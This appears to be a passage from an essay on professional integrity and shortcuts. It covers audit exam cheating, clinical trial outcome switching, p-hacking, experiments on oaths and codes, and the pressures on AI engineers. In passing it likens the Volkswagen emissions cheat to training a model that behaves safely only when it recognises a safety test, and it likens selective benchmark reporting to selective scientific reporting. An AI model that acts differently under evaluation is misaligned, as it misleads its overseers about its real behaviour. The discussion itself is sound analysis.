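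Exam cheating also happened outside the United States. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for five years of answer sharing, and Compliance Week's *KPMG Netherlands fined record $25M by PCAOB for exam cheating* reports that this firm, too, had misinformed regulators.

### Hollow, or blind?

Accountants' professional identity seems to have had some force, although the cheating on an ethics exam makes it easy to believe that they behaved well only under inspection. If nobody at KPMG had cared about integrity, Britt would not have needed a cover story. The small group with the lists acted as if they expected colleagues to condemn them, and they were right, since one partner's suspicion was enough to end the scheme.

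Professional identity failed to prevent some offences even when colleagues could see them. Secrecy could explain why it did not prevent the theft of the lists, but not the exam cheating, because staff emailed answers to one another. Many of the EY staff who knew and stayed silent said they had not realized that sharing answers was cheating, or did not want to get colleagues into trouble. The first excuse is hard to accept, because the firm had told them in capital letters that it was cheating. Auditors in 1937 also knew that stock was going uncounted.

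Colleagues therefore had to see the act and regard it as a betrayal of the job. Auditors apparently felt that way about stealing the inspectors' list but saw a compulsory exam as a chore that got in the way of real work. It is uncertain how common this attitude was, because although the SEC counted the people who cheated, nobody counted those who turned down an answer key.

### An inspectorate under pressure

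Outside inspection can weaken too. Since 2025 the SEC has replaced all but one of the board members of the PCAOB, which it oversees, and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. Inspectors found deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in both 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At EY the rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 5 per cent in 2025.

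George Kramer, a lawyer who spent twelve years at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved so much so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and that the odds of the latest drop being due to chance are 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a study to explain the previous year's improvement but none for this one. It also dated the four reports over nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings, but he admits that he is speculating about a confidential process.

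KPMG's 2016 results also looked like progress until the PCAOB checked ten audits that nobody had prepared for inspection. Outsiders cannot run a similar test on the inspectors because the law keeps draft findings secret. Kramer suggests that Congress and the audit committees of the firms' clients ask to see what changed between the drafts and the published reports.

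## How journals turned selective reporting into a bar to publication

Researchers need publications to win jobs and grants, so a condition set by the best academic journals affects research all over the world, even though journals cannot inspect laboratories or take away anyone's licence. Editors have used this power against selective reporting, in which researchers measure many things and publish only the flattering results. Among older forms of misconduct, it is one of the closest to benchmark gaming, in which a lab might test a model under ten settings and publish only the best score. In both cases, readers are misled even if every published figure is genuine.

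### Hidden trials and switched outcomes

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who do not, or who receive a different one. Its outcomes are what the researchers measure, and the primary outcome is the one they designed the trial to test. Suppose the primary outcome in a trial of a heart drug is death, and the researchers find no difference between the groups. They also recorded ten other outcomes, and patients who took the drug happened to have less chest pain. If the researchers write up the trial as a study of chest pain, doctors may take a coincidence for proof. If they publish nothing, doctors will judge the drug by its other trials, which may be the ones that went well.

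Medical authors had argued for more than thirty years over the need to publish every trial, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, a history of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). A 1997 American law required researchers to register some trials of treatments for serious conditions, and in 2000 the government opened a free public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. But most registration remained voluntary, and most trials went unregistered.

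In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, published *Clinical Trial Registration*. The editors admitted that they, like researchers, were less excited by trials in which a treatment failed. Their 11 journals would no longer consider unregistered trials for publication. Any trial that began recruiting after 1 July 2005 had to register before it enrolled patients, and older trials had until 13 September 2005. Each entry had to state the hypothesis and the primary and secondary outcomes, and be free for anyone to read.

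Drug companies and researchers resisted registration at first, fearing it would be burdensome and stifle competition (Bhatt, 2008, *Registration of clinical trials*). It probably helped that the editors acted together, since a single journal that required registration could have lost important trials to its rivals.

### The rush to register

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, with a spike in the weeks around the 13 September deadline. The number of treatment trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825. Companies also registered more trials that the 1997 law did not cover, up from 77 to 1,348, which suggests that they were responding to the journals.

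Part of the spike came from a backlog of older trials. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that registrations in Japan also peaked around September 2005, but then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. The American registry kept growing and held 36,249 trials, according to *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007).

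Some companies registered their trials but revealed very little. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries did not identify the drug. That month the ICMJE's editors warned in *Update on Trials Registration* (2005) that they would reject entries with meaningless phrases such as "investigational drug". By October only one of Merck's 184 entries did not identify the drug. But the registry did not require a primary outcome, and companies left that field blank in 24 per cent of their new entries. Novartis filled it in for 8 of 239 trials. If it is blank, nobody can tell from the registry whether the researchers later switched outcomes.

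The journals also published some unregistered trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study of ten leading medical journals, in which 28 per cent of the published trials were unregistered.

### Did registration change the results?

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

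Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, much as in the earlier period.

Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the fall, because they could not rule out other explanations. Ordinary heart care might have improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Tougher comparisons for newer drugs did not seem to explain the fall, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60 and 64 per cent). Industry sponsorship should have pushed results in the other direction.

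The dates are another reason for caution. The fall began about five years before the journals' deadline, so the journals' rule cannot explain it. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the registry opened. Many of them probably registered after they had begun, which protects less against switching outcomes than registering at the start. The study fits the idea that declaring outcomes in advance prevents false successes, but it is weak evidence for it.

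### The COMPare letters

A registry entry exposes a switched outcome only if somebody compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for the outcomes that researchers had specified before each trial began, using the registry when they could find no protocol from before the trial. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, because researchers can have good reasons to change their plans.

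They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. On average, each paper added 5.4 new outcomes without saying they were new. Most of the 756 discrepancies were less serious than a switched primary outcome, since only 23 concerned primary outcomes. The team also counted discrepancies whether or not they affected the paper's conclusion. Still, 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome.

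The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Both had signed the 2004 statement, as had *The Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which were also in the study. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but took an average of 150 days to do so.

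Editors gave various reasons for not acting. *JAMA* said that errors in registry entries were more a matter for the people who ran the registries. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their papers reported unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues only wanted researchers to declare changes to their outcomes, so this reply would better suit someone who wanted to forbid them.

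An editor can check in seconds whether a trial has a registration number. Comparing the outcomes in the paper with those in the registry takes hours, and publishing a correction draws attention to the journal's failure. The registration requirement therefore worked much better at getting trials registered than at making papers match their registry entries.

### How p-hacking works

Psychologists had a similar problem with data analysis. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. So if a treatment does nothing, a single planned analysis has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive, a result that wrongly suggests an effect. P-hacking means running several analyses and reporting only those that reach significance. The chance of at least one false positive rises to about 23 per cent with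 five independent analyses (1 − 0.95⁵) and to just over half with 14.

Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so each extra one adds less than this. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) reports simulations that allow for the overlap. The basic simulated study compares groups of 20 people, with no real difference between the groups.

| What the researcher tries | Chance of a false positive |
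|---|---|
| One planned analysis | 5% |
| Two related measures, and their average | 9.5% |
| A second test after adding 10 people to each group | 7.7% |
| Three groups, with the option of leaving one out | 12.6% |
| Allowing for gender in different ways | 11.7% |
| All four of these tricks | 60.7% |

Each trick looks harmless, but a researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to find an effect that does not exist. In 2011 the same three psychologists used such methods on real volunteers to produce an impossible result. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Experimental Research Statistics* recounts how they found a statistically significant effect in which people who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than people who had heard another tune.

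### From jaywalking to robbing a bank

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, surveyed psychologists at major American universities anonymously, and 2,155 of them (36 per cent) responded. To encourage honesty, they promised some respondents a charity donation that would increase with the truthfulness of their answers, as estimated by a scoring formula. In this group, 67 per cent admitted leaving some of a study's measures out of a paper, and 58 per cent admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Only 1.7 per cent admitted falsifying data.

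The survey counted anyone who had done these things even once, and some had good reasons. For example, two measures of the same thing may agree, so reporting both adds little.

People who admitted to a practice usually defended it. On a scale from 0 (indefensible) to 2 (defensible), those who had left out measures gave themselves an average of 1.84, while those who had falsified data gave themselves 0.16. In a follow-up survey, psychologists rated the same ten practices in general, whether or not they had used them, and average ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.73 across branches of psychology. John and colleagues concluded that researchers excused their own use of practices they considered indefensible overall. Part of the gap could arise simply because the people who use a practice are likely to be those who see least wrong with it.

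Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later wrote that everyone had known p-hacking was wrong, but thought it was "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk". Their simulations persuaded them that it was wrong the way robbing a bank is.

Two other events in 2011 made psychologists more willing to listen. A leading journal published nine experiments that supposedly showed people responding to future events, and the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel confessed to fabricating data for years.

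Methodologists in other fields had warned about the same problem since at least 1957, with little visible effect. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the earlier critics had not shown how much damage it did, or had not offered a practical way to stop it. Their own proposal required little work from researchers, who would state how they had decided on the number of participants and list every measure, experimental condition and exclusion. The three expected other psychologists to ignore it, but not to oppose it. Editors at the *Journal of Consumer Research* rejected it, partly because it might dull "some of the joy scholars may find in their craft".

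*Psychological Science* and one other prominent journal required disclosure. Elsewhere, some reviewers began pasting a standard request for it into every review. Many researchers also took up preregistration, filing a dated analysis plan before looking at the data. On one website, this involves answering eight short questions, and more than 1,000 people used the site in its first year.

Medicine had gone through much the same sequence. Medical authors had warned for decades that unpublished trials distorted the evidence. From 2000, ClinicalTrials.gov gave researchers a free way to register their trials, but this did little by itself. After about five years, universities and similar bodies had only 273 trials of treatments on the registry. Journals then made registration a condition of publication, and these institutions added more than 4,500 trials in under five months.

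Where nobody enforced the full set of recommendations, researchers tended to adopt the easiest one. Simmons and colleagues had also suggested a minimum of 20 participants per group, which they later considered their least important recommendation. Of the 23 papers they examined that cited their advice on disclosure, only four cited all of the main requirements. The most common kind of citation mentioned only the 20-participant minimum.

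### Giving up a habit without disgrace

Nelson and colleagues wrote that they had p-hacked for many years. They argued that most people who did it were honest researchers trying to make sense of messy results, and that psychologists could agree on better methods without settling how many past findings were false. This let researchers change their habits without confessing to fraud. Like Bosk's surgeons, they could treat an error as a lesson, as long as nobody repeated it.

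P-hacking has therefore gone from tolerated to frowned on, and it can now contribute to a scandal. The food researcher Brian Wansink fell from prominence after sceptics examined his papers, but they found many errors in his data as well as his statistics, so his case does not show that p-hacking alone ends careers. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (Gelman, 2018) quotes a commentary noting that many scientists p-hack without realizing that it makes their results unreliable.

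### Accepting papers before the results exist

Registered reports remove most of the reward for p-hacking. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This reduces G, the gain from a shortcut in the earlier inequality for when one is worth taking, so preventing p-hacking depends less on catching or condemning anyone. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

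In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues considered it plausible that the format had reduced selective publication or false positives, but researchers chose whether to use it. If researchers tended to use it for riskier ideas, or to retest findings they already doubted, more of their hypotheses would have failed anyway.

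*Preregistration in practice* lists two other comparisons, which found smaller gaps. Both counted studies with an ordinary preregistered plan together with registered reports. Positive results made up 64 per cent of the preregistered papers against 79 per cent of the rest in one, and 48 against 66 per cent in the other. A plan alone may curb selective reporting less than a journal's promise to publish does, because a researcher whose planned analysis fails still has a reason to look for a better result. Registered reports are also optional at most journals that offer them, so a psychologist who wants to p-hack can submit an ordinary paper.

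## Do oaths, codes and professional identity change conduct?

Medical journals changed researchers' conduct by refusing their papers. An oath or a code of ethics is far easier to introduce, and pride in an occupation could in theory restrain people whom nobody is checking. It is hard to tell from history whether these gentler methods work, because editors, engineers and accountants were under other pressures too when they tightened their rules. Researchers can separate the effects in experiments by giving randomly chosen people an oath, a code or a reminder of their job, and comparing them with the rest.

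### Bankers tossing coins

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They randomly assigned 61 to answer seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them. The other 67 answered questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew beforehand whether heads or tails would win about $20 on each toss, so a liar could claim up to $200. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid only those who had won at least as much as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

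Nobody could tell whether any one banker had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses. The bankers who answered the unrelated questions reported winning 51.6 per cent, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had just been thinking about work reported winning 58.2 per cent. If nobody in this second group lied to lose, they must have reported about 16 per cent of their losing tosses as wins (50 + 0.16 × 50 = 58). If the questions made no difference, a gap at least this large between the groups would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

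Cohn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 133 people from other industries, such as manufacturing and telecommunications, and found that thinking about work had no significant effect on them. The researchers concluded that the culture of banking weakened the bankers' honesty, not that the bankers were dishonest people. Akerlof and Kranton's formula for identity allows for this, since it describes workers as drawn towards whatever is considered ideal in their occupation.

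In this case the ideal may have been money. The bankers who had thought about work agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success, but they did not care more about being the best at what they did. People who agreed with the statement about status reported more wins. The researchers also asked 142 other bank employees to guess how many wins their colleagues would report, and questions about work did not change the guesses. This fits poorly with an explanation based on norms, since in Bicchieri's account people follow a norm partly because of what they expect others to do.

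Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, accepted the numbers but disputed the conclusion. Bankers know that the public thinks they are dishonest, and a reminder of their job may have led them to act out the stereotype. The cause would then be bankers' reputation rather than a norm among them. They also pointed out that no question is truly neutral, so thinking about leisure might have made one group of bankers unusually honest, rather than thinking about work making the other dishonest.

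Some of the original data fit this second objection. The 142 employees who made guesses expected more wins than the bankers in the comparison group reported (57.1 against 51.6 per cent). In another experiment, students reported winning about 57 per cent of their tosses whether or not they had answered questions about banks. The bankers who had thought about work were therefore about as honest as the students, and the other bankers were more honest than both. But the students could win only $5 a toss, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

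### The same test at other banks

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 employees of a bank in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 employees of one in the Middle East. They found no significant difference between bankers who had answered questions about work and those who had not. The table shows the share of tosses that people reported as wins, and splits the Asia-Pacific sample by whether people had heard of this kind of research.

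| Group | Prize per winning toss | After unrelated questions | After questions about work or banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers in the 2014 study | $20 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Students in the 2014 study | $5 | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Asia-Pacific bankers who did not know such research | $14 | 52% | 53% |
| Asia-Pacific bankers who did | $14 | 55% | 56% |

In the original study, people who were reminded of their work claimed, on average, about two-thirds of a win more in ten coin tosses than people who weren't. At the Asia-Pacific bank, the difference was about a tenth of a win. Both groups there claimed slightly more wins than a fair coin would produce, so some people were lying, but the reminder had little effect on how much they lied.

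A reminder would also have no effect if it failed to make people think about banking. The researchers checked this by asking people to complete words such as "_oney" and counting the banking terms. In the Asia-Pacific bank, those who had answered questions about work found more banking words, as expected. In the Middle Eastern bank they did not, but that may only mean that the puzzles suited the region poorly. People there commonly turned "_ _oker" into "cooker", a local word for a stove, and of the 71 people who had been thinking about work, 47 completed "_ _ock" as "clock" and only two as "stock".

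The two studies also differed in what participants were told. The original was presented as a study of life and satisfaction, whereas the description of the new one mentioned norms and attitudes among professionals, which might have put people on their guard. This difference probably matters little, because *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (2022) tested it directly with coins and dice and found that it barely changed how much people cheated.

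The choice of banks is a more serious problem. Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Rahwan and Fasolo (2019), in *After 2008 the reputation of bankers took a nosedive*, acknowledge that after the publicity about the first study, perhaps only banks confident in their culture would let researchers in.

Cohn and colleagues made the same point in their published reply, summarised in Ritter (2019), *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*. They said the bank they studied had been involved in several prominent legal disputes over its business practices, and that banks with such a history were less likely to volunteer. They added that a commercial bank differs from one that trades and manages investments, and that they had never meant to suggest that every bank had a bad culture. A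 University of Zurich summary published with the original study supports this last claim, stating that the results do not apply to the banking industry in general.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the original finding very hard to test. If the effect exists only in troubled institutions, and those institutions refuse to take part, no replication can count against it. The original sample was also small, so the result could be due to chance. At most, the two studies suggest that thinking about the job makes people less honest in some workplaces, and neither found that it made bankers more honest.

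### Promises and reminders

An oath, unlike a reminder, is a promise. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and chosen. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Some players took one of the oaths first, and others took none.

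Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about one oath would appear to work by chance, so ten is strong evidence that some oaths do work. But the other eleven had no significant effect, and neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best. An organisation that writes its own oath without testing it could easily choose one that doesn't work.

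The players also took the oath just before they had a chance to cheat, in a game with no boss, deadline or colleagues. An engineer who swears an oath at a graduation ceremony may not face a serious temptation for ten years. The experiment provides little evidence about whether an oath's effect lasts that long.

General moral reminders have done worse. In a 2008 experiment, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked people to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. Participants then worked on number puzzles and could cheat by exaggerating how many they had solved. Those who had recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solutions on average, which suggested that the reminder had curbed cheating.

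Nineteen laboratories led by Bruno Verschuere and Ewout Meijer later repeated the experiment with a total of 4,674 participants and could not reproduce the result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. If anything, those who had recalled the commandments claimed slightly more solutions than the others. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more solutions, and the original reduction of 1.45 lies far outside it.

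One plausible reason for the different results is that players who have just sworn to report honestly in a task would have to break that promise to cheat, while recalling a list of commandments involves no promise. However, the two experiments used different games, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

### The Dutch banker's oath

After the financial crisis, the Netherlands required senior executives in the financial sector to swear an oath from 2013, and since 2015 the law has required it of everyone who works in the sector. They promise, among other things, to weigh the interests of everyone involved while putting the customer's interests at the centre. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reports research finding that two-thirds of the staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it. The finance minister replied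 that those who broke it could face disciplinary proceedings and look for another job.

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested whether mentioning the oath changed what bankers did at work. They sent 51 trained people to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks, each posing as a customer who was considering borrowing €8,000 to buy a car and had €12,000 in uncommitted savings. A Dutch household budgeting institute advised someone in this position to keep €3,800 for emergencies. That left €8,200, enough to buy the car without paying interest on a loan, but the bank would earn more if the customer borrowed.

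At a third of the branches, the customers only asked for advice. At another third, they first said they had heard that every bank employee had taken an oath, and asked what it was for. At the rest, they complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, and asked how this one protected its clients' interests.

When asked about neither the oath nor clients' interests, 31 of 67 advisers (46 per cent) recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. After the question about the oath, 20 of 67 did (30 per cent), a statistically significant fall. After the question about clients' interests, 24 did, which was not significantly lower than 31. Weitzel and Kirchler infer that the oath does more than remind advisers of their customers. But the results for the two questions differed by only four advisers, so the study is weak evidence that the oath itself caused the fall.

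The advice also improved less than the headline figure suggests. Most of the advisers who stopped favouring the loan seem to have become neutral. Neutral advice rose from three cases to twelve, while the number of advisers who favoured using savings rose only from 33 to 35. The average balance of advice between the loan and savings did not change significantly.

Every adviser in the study had already sworn the oath, including the 31 who pushed the loan. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a customer mentioning the oath, and cannot show how bankers would behave if they had never taken it. Nearly half of these advisers were still willing to put the bank first after swearing the oath.

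Even the question's effect may have had little to do with conscience. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals why an adviser might recommend a loan less strongly to a customer who asked about the oath. About 48 per cent thought the question would make the adviser feel morally obliged or remind them of the customer's interests. Another 30 per cent thought it would signal that the customer might complain, and 20 per cent that the customer understood finance. Advisers may therefore have reacted partly to a greater risk of trouble, as auditors did when they expected an inspection.

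The risk of a formal ruling was tiny. The foundation that enforces the oath issued 3 rulings in 2016, 11 in 2017, 24 in 2018 and 21 in 2019, when about 87,000 bank employees were subject to it. Even in the busiest year, that was about one ruling for every 3,600 people.

Before the results were known, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch experts in financial regulation and policy to predict them. Their predictions implied that mentioning the oath would cut the share of advisers who favoured the loan from 63 to 37 per cent. The experts overestimated both how many advisers would favour the loan when the oath was not mentioned and how much mentioning it would reduce that share. Ordinary working people came closer, with predictions of 45 and 38 per cent. Training may be no better than an oath. Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier Dutch study that used similar undercover visits and found that a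 bank's ethics course had no effect on its advisers' recommendations.

### Reading a code

Software developers have had a code of ethics since 1972, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted one. It is meant as a basis for ethical decisions, but it does not bind non-members. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested its effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

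The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. Half of them, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. All the participants then decided what to do in eleven situations, most adapted from problems programmers had posted online. The situations involved matters such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting a fault.

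The code made no significant difference to the answers of either students or professionals in any of the eleven situations. The researchers tracked whether each student had opened the page with the code or spent time on it. Two had not, and excluding them did not change the result.

The experiment asked people what they would do, and they might behave less honourably in practice. A larger sample might also have revealed a small effect. The comparison group had read about strong ethical standards too, so the experiment tested whether the code added anything to a general statement of that kind. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two in which they did not. The experiment does not show that codes never matter, because it tested a code that nobody enforced and that people could ignore without losing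 the respect of colleagues in the scenarios.

One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed some diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write such software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who had not. AI engineers would be doing much the same if they trained a model to behave safely only when it recognised a safety test.

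Nineteen students mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories. None of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Only one of the professionals mentioned the scandal.

This difference did not come from random assignment. Students who follow the news may be more careful people, or those who refused to write the software may have been readier to bring up the scandal. Still, the difference suggests a cheap experiment that nobody in these studies tried, which is to teach one group of engineers a code and another the story of a named company that was caught. A case can show what the forbidden act looks like from inside an ordinary job and what followed for those involved, which a code usually does not. For Volkswagen, the scandal had cost about $30 billion by 2017.

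### What the occupation admires

These experiments give little support to the idea that a stronger professional identity is good in itself. In Cohn's bank study, if the result was real, employees lied more when their professional identity was stronger. The effect on conduct depends on which acts the identity covers and what members of the occupation admire in one another.

Admiring success does not necessarily lead to dishonesty. Bankers in the Middle Eastern sample who cared more about being the best reported more wins, but Rahwan and colleagues found no such link when they combined their data with Cohn's. People in a competitive occupation can also compete at honesty, as journalists do when they expose a rival's fake. AI engineers who prize winning could likewise give credit to whoever finds a flaw that everyone else missed in a safety test. If they credit only the team with the top score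 or the earliest release, the same ambition encourages safety shortcuts.

An occupation's standing rules also lose force if its employers overlook a bad record. Weitzel and Kirchler cite research by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, which found that 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct between 2005 and 2015, and more than 15 per cent at some of the largest firms. These figures do not show how many advisers had lost a job over their misconduct. But a firm where that many advisers have a record can hardly regard misconduct as a disgrace, even if its code of conduct forbids it.

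The most promising results came when somebody raised a specific duty just before a decision, through a promise in the tax game and a question from the Dutch customers. An AI lab could similarly ask the people who ran a safety test to sign a statement, on the day they report the results, that they have listed every test they ran and every change they made to the scoring. This statement would resemble an engineer's seal more than a graduation oath. It would also make a false report harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, which should help even with people the promise itself doesn't influence.

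Even if professional identity leads people to object within their company, it may not lead them to report the problem outside it. McNamara and colleagues note that some of Volkswagen's software engineers raised concerns about the test-evading software with their managers but did not report it to the authorities.

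## What AI engineers share as an occupation, and what they lack

AI engineers, meaning here the researchers and programmers who build, train and test models, need no licence, and a lab may hire whoever it likes. American reporters also needed no licence, yet they made inventing stories a disgrace. Rivals could check what reporters published, but much of what an AI engineer does never leaves the company.

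| Feature | Occupations that punish shortcuts | AI engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Structural engineers normally need a suitable degree and years of practice | Many have advanced degrees, but no course is compulsory |
| Entry | Auditors and structural engineers pass exams to get a licence | A job offer is enough |
| Code of conduct | Licensing boards can enforce theirs | The ACM's code binds only its members, and each lab writes its own policies |
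| Power to expel | A board can revoke a licence | A lab can dismiss someone, but a rival can hire them |
| Employers | Reporters can choose among many publications | A few labs build the most capable models |
| Pay | Auditors may not own shares in a company they audit | Many own shares in the lab whose models they test |
| Secrecy | Anyone can read a reporter's stories | Training data and unpublished test results are usually confidential |

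Owning shares gives a tester a personal stake in the release date. Suppose a tester holds $2 million in shares and a month's delay would lower the share price by 2 per cent. Reporting a fault that causes the delay would cost the tester $40,000. Hiding the fault might cost more, since a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that halves the share price is an expected loss of $50,000. But the tester may hope to sell before any scandal breaks.

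AI engineers have some of what a profession needs. They meet at the same conferences and publish research under their own names. They also move between a small number of labs, so a hiring manager can often find someone who has worked with an applicant. Reputations can therefore spread without an official register of engineers. If the few leading labs all refused to hire a known cheat, that person would have nowhere comparable to work. The labs could also exclude an engineer they all considered a nuisance, and that engineer would have no hearing at which to respond.

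AI engineers also lack an independent forum where they can bring hard decisions. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), which draws on earlier studies of AI developers, argues that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but have no robust community to examine their choices. It also discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that each can blame someone else.

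### The price of objecting

Interviews suggest that engineers who raise ethical concerns already suffer for it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a researcher interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Their colleagues were generally friendly, but launch dates and performance targets took priority, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. One employee, called Dave in the study, left his company because he expected to have to become a whistleblower and saw no protection if he did. The researcher contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

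For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025) interviewed 22 people who called themselves advocates of responsible AI (RAI), the industry's term for work on issues such as fairness, privacy and safety. Sixteen worked at the same company as two of the researchers, and only eight had this work in their job descriptions. Some had found that colleagues saw them as opponents, and one had heard someone warn that "the RAI people will not be happy". Some avoided the term "responsible AI" with product teams and talked about good design instead. An interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* also avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics".

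This concealment is significant because, in Goffman's account of stigma, people hide what would discredit them. It could also be innocent, since talking about the product is a sensible way to persuade an engineer. But one advocate reported that an executive kept treating even a business case for a responsible AI goal as an accusation of racism. Duran and colleagues connect such experiences with the "moral-mum effect", employees' reluctance to call a problem at work an ethical one because doing so seems to accuse a colleague. Making a shortcut disgraceful requires people to overcome this reluctance and call the shortcut an ethical problem.

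More recent interviews had similar findings. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes Alessia Vlasceanu's study of AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name risks in their systems and safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority to add those safeguards. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Vlasceanu said that raising concerns "costs you professionally", and that employers did not reward the work that ethics requires. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that several practitioners used the term "ethical fatigue" for the strain of repeatedly raising concerns about fairness where speed mattered more.

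A 2023 survey of 1,304 IT professionals by BCS, a British professional body for computing, gives some idea of how often employers respond badly to ethical concerns. According to Tech Monitor, 19 per cent had met an ethical challenge in the past year while deploying a high-stakes system. Of that group, 41 per cent (roughly 100 people) received no support from their organisation, and 13 per cent (roughly 30) said they were threatened with discipline or dismissal if they reported such concerns. Just over a third had talked the problem through with a manager or colleagues.

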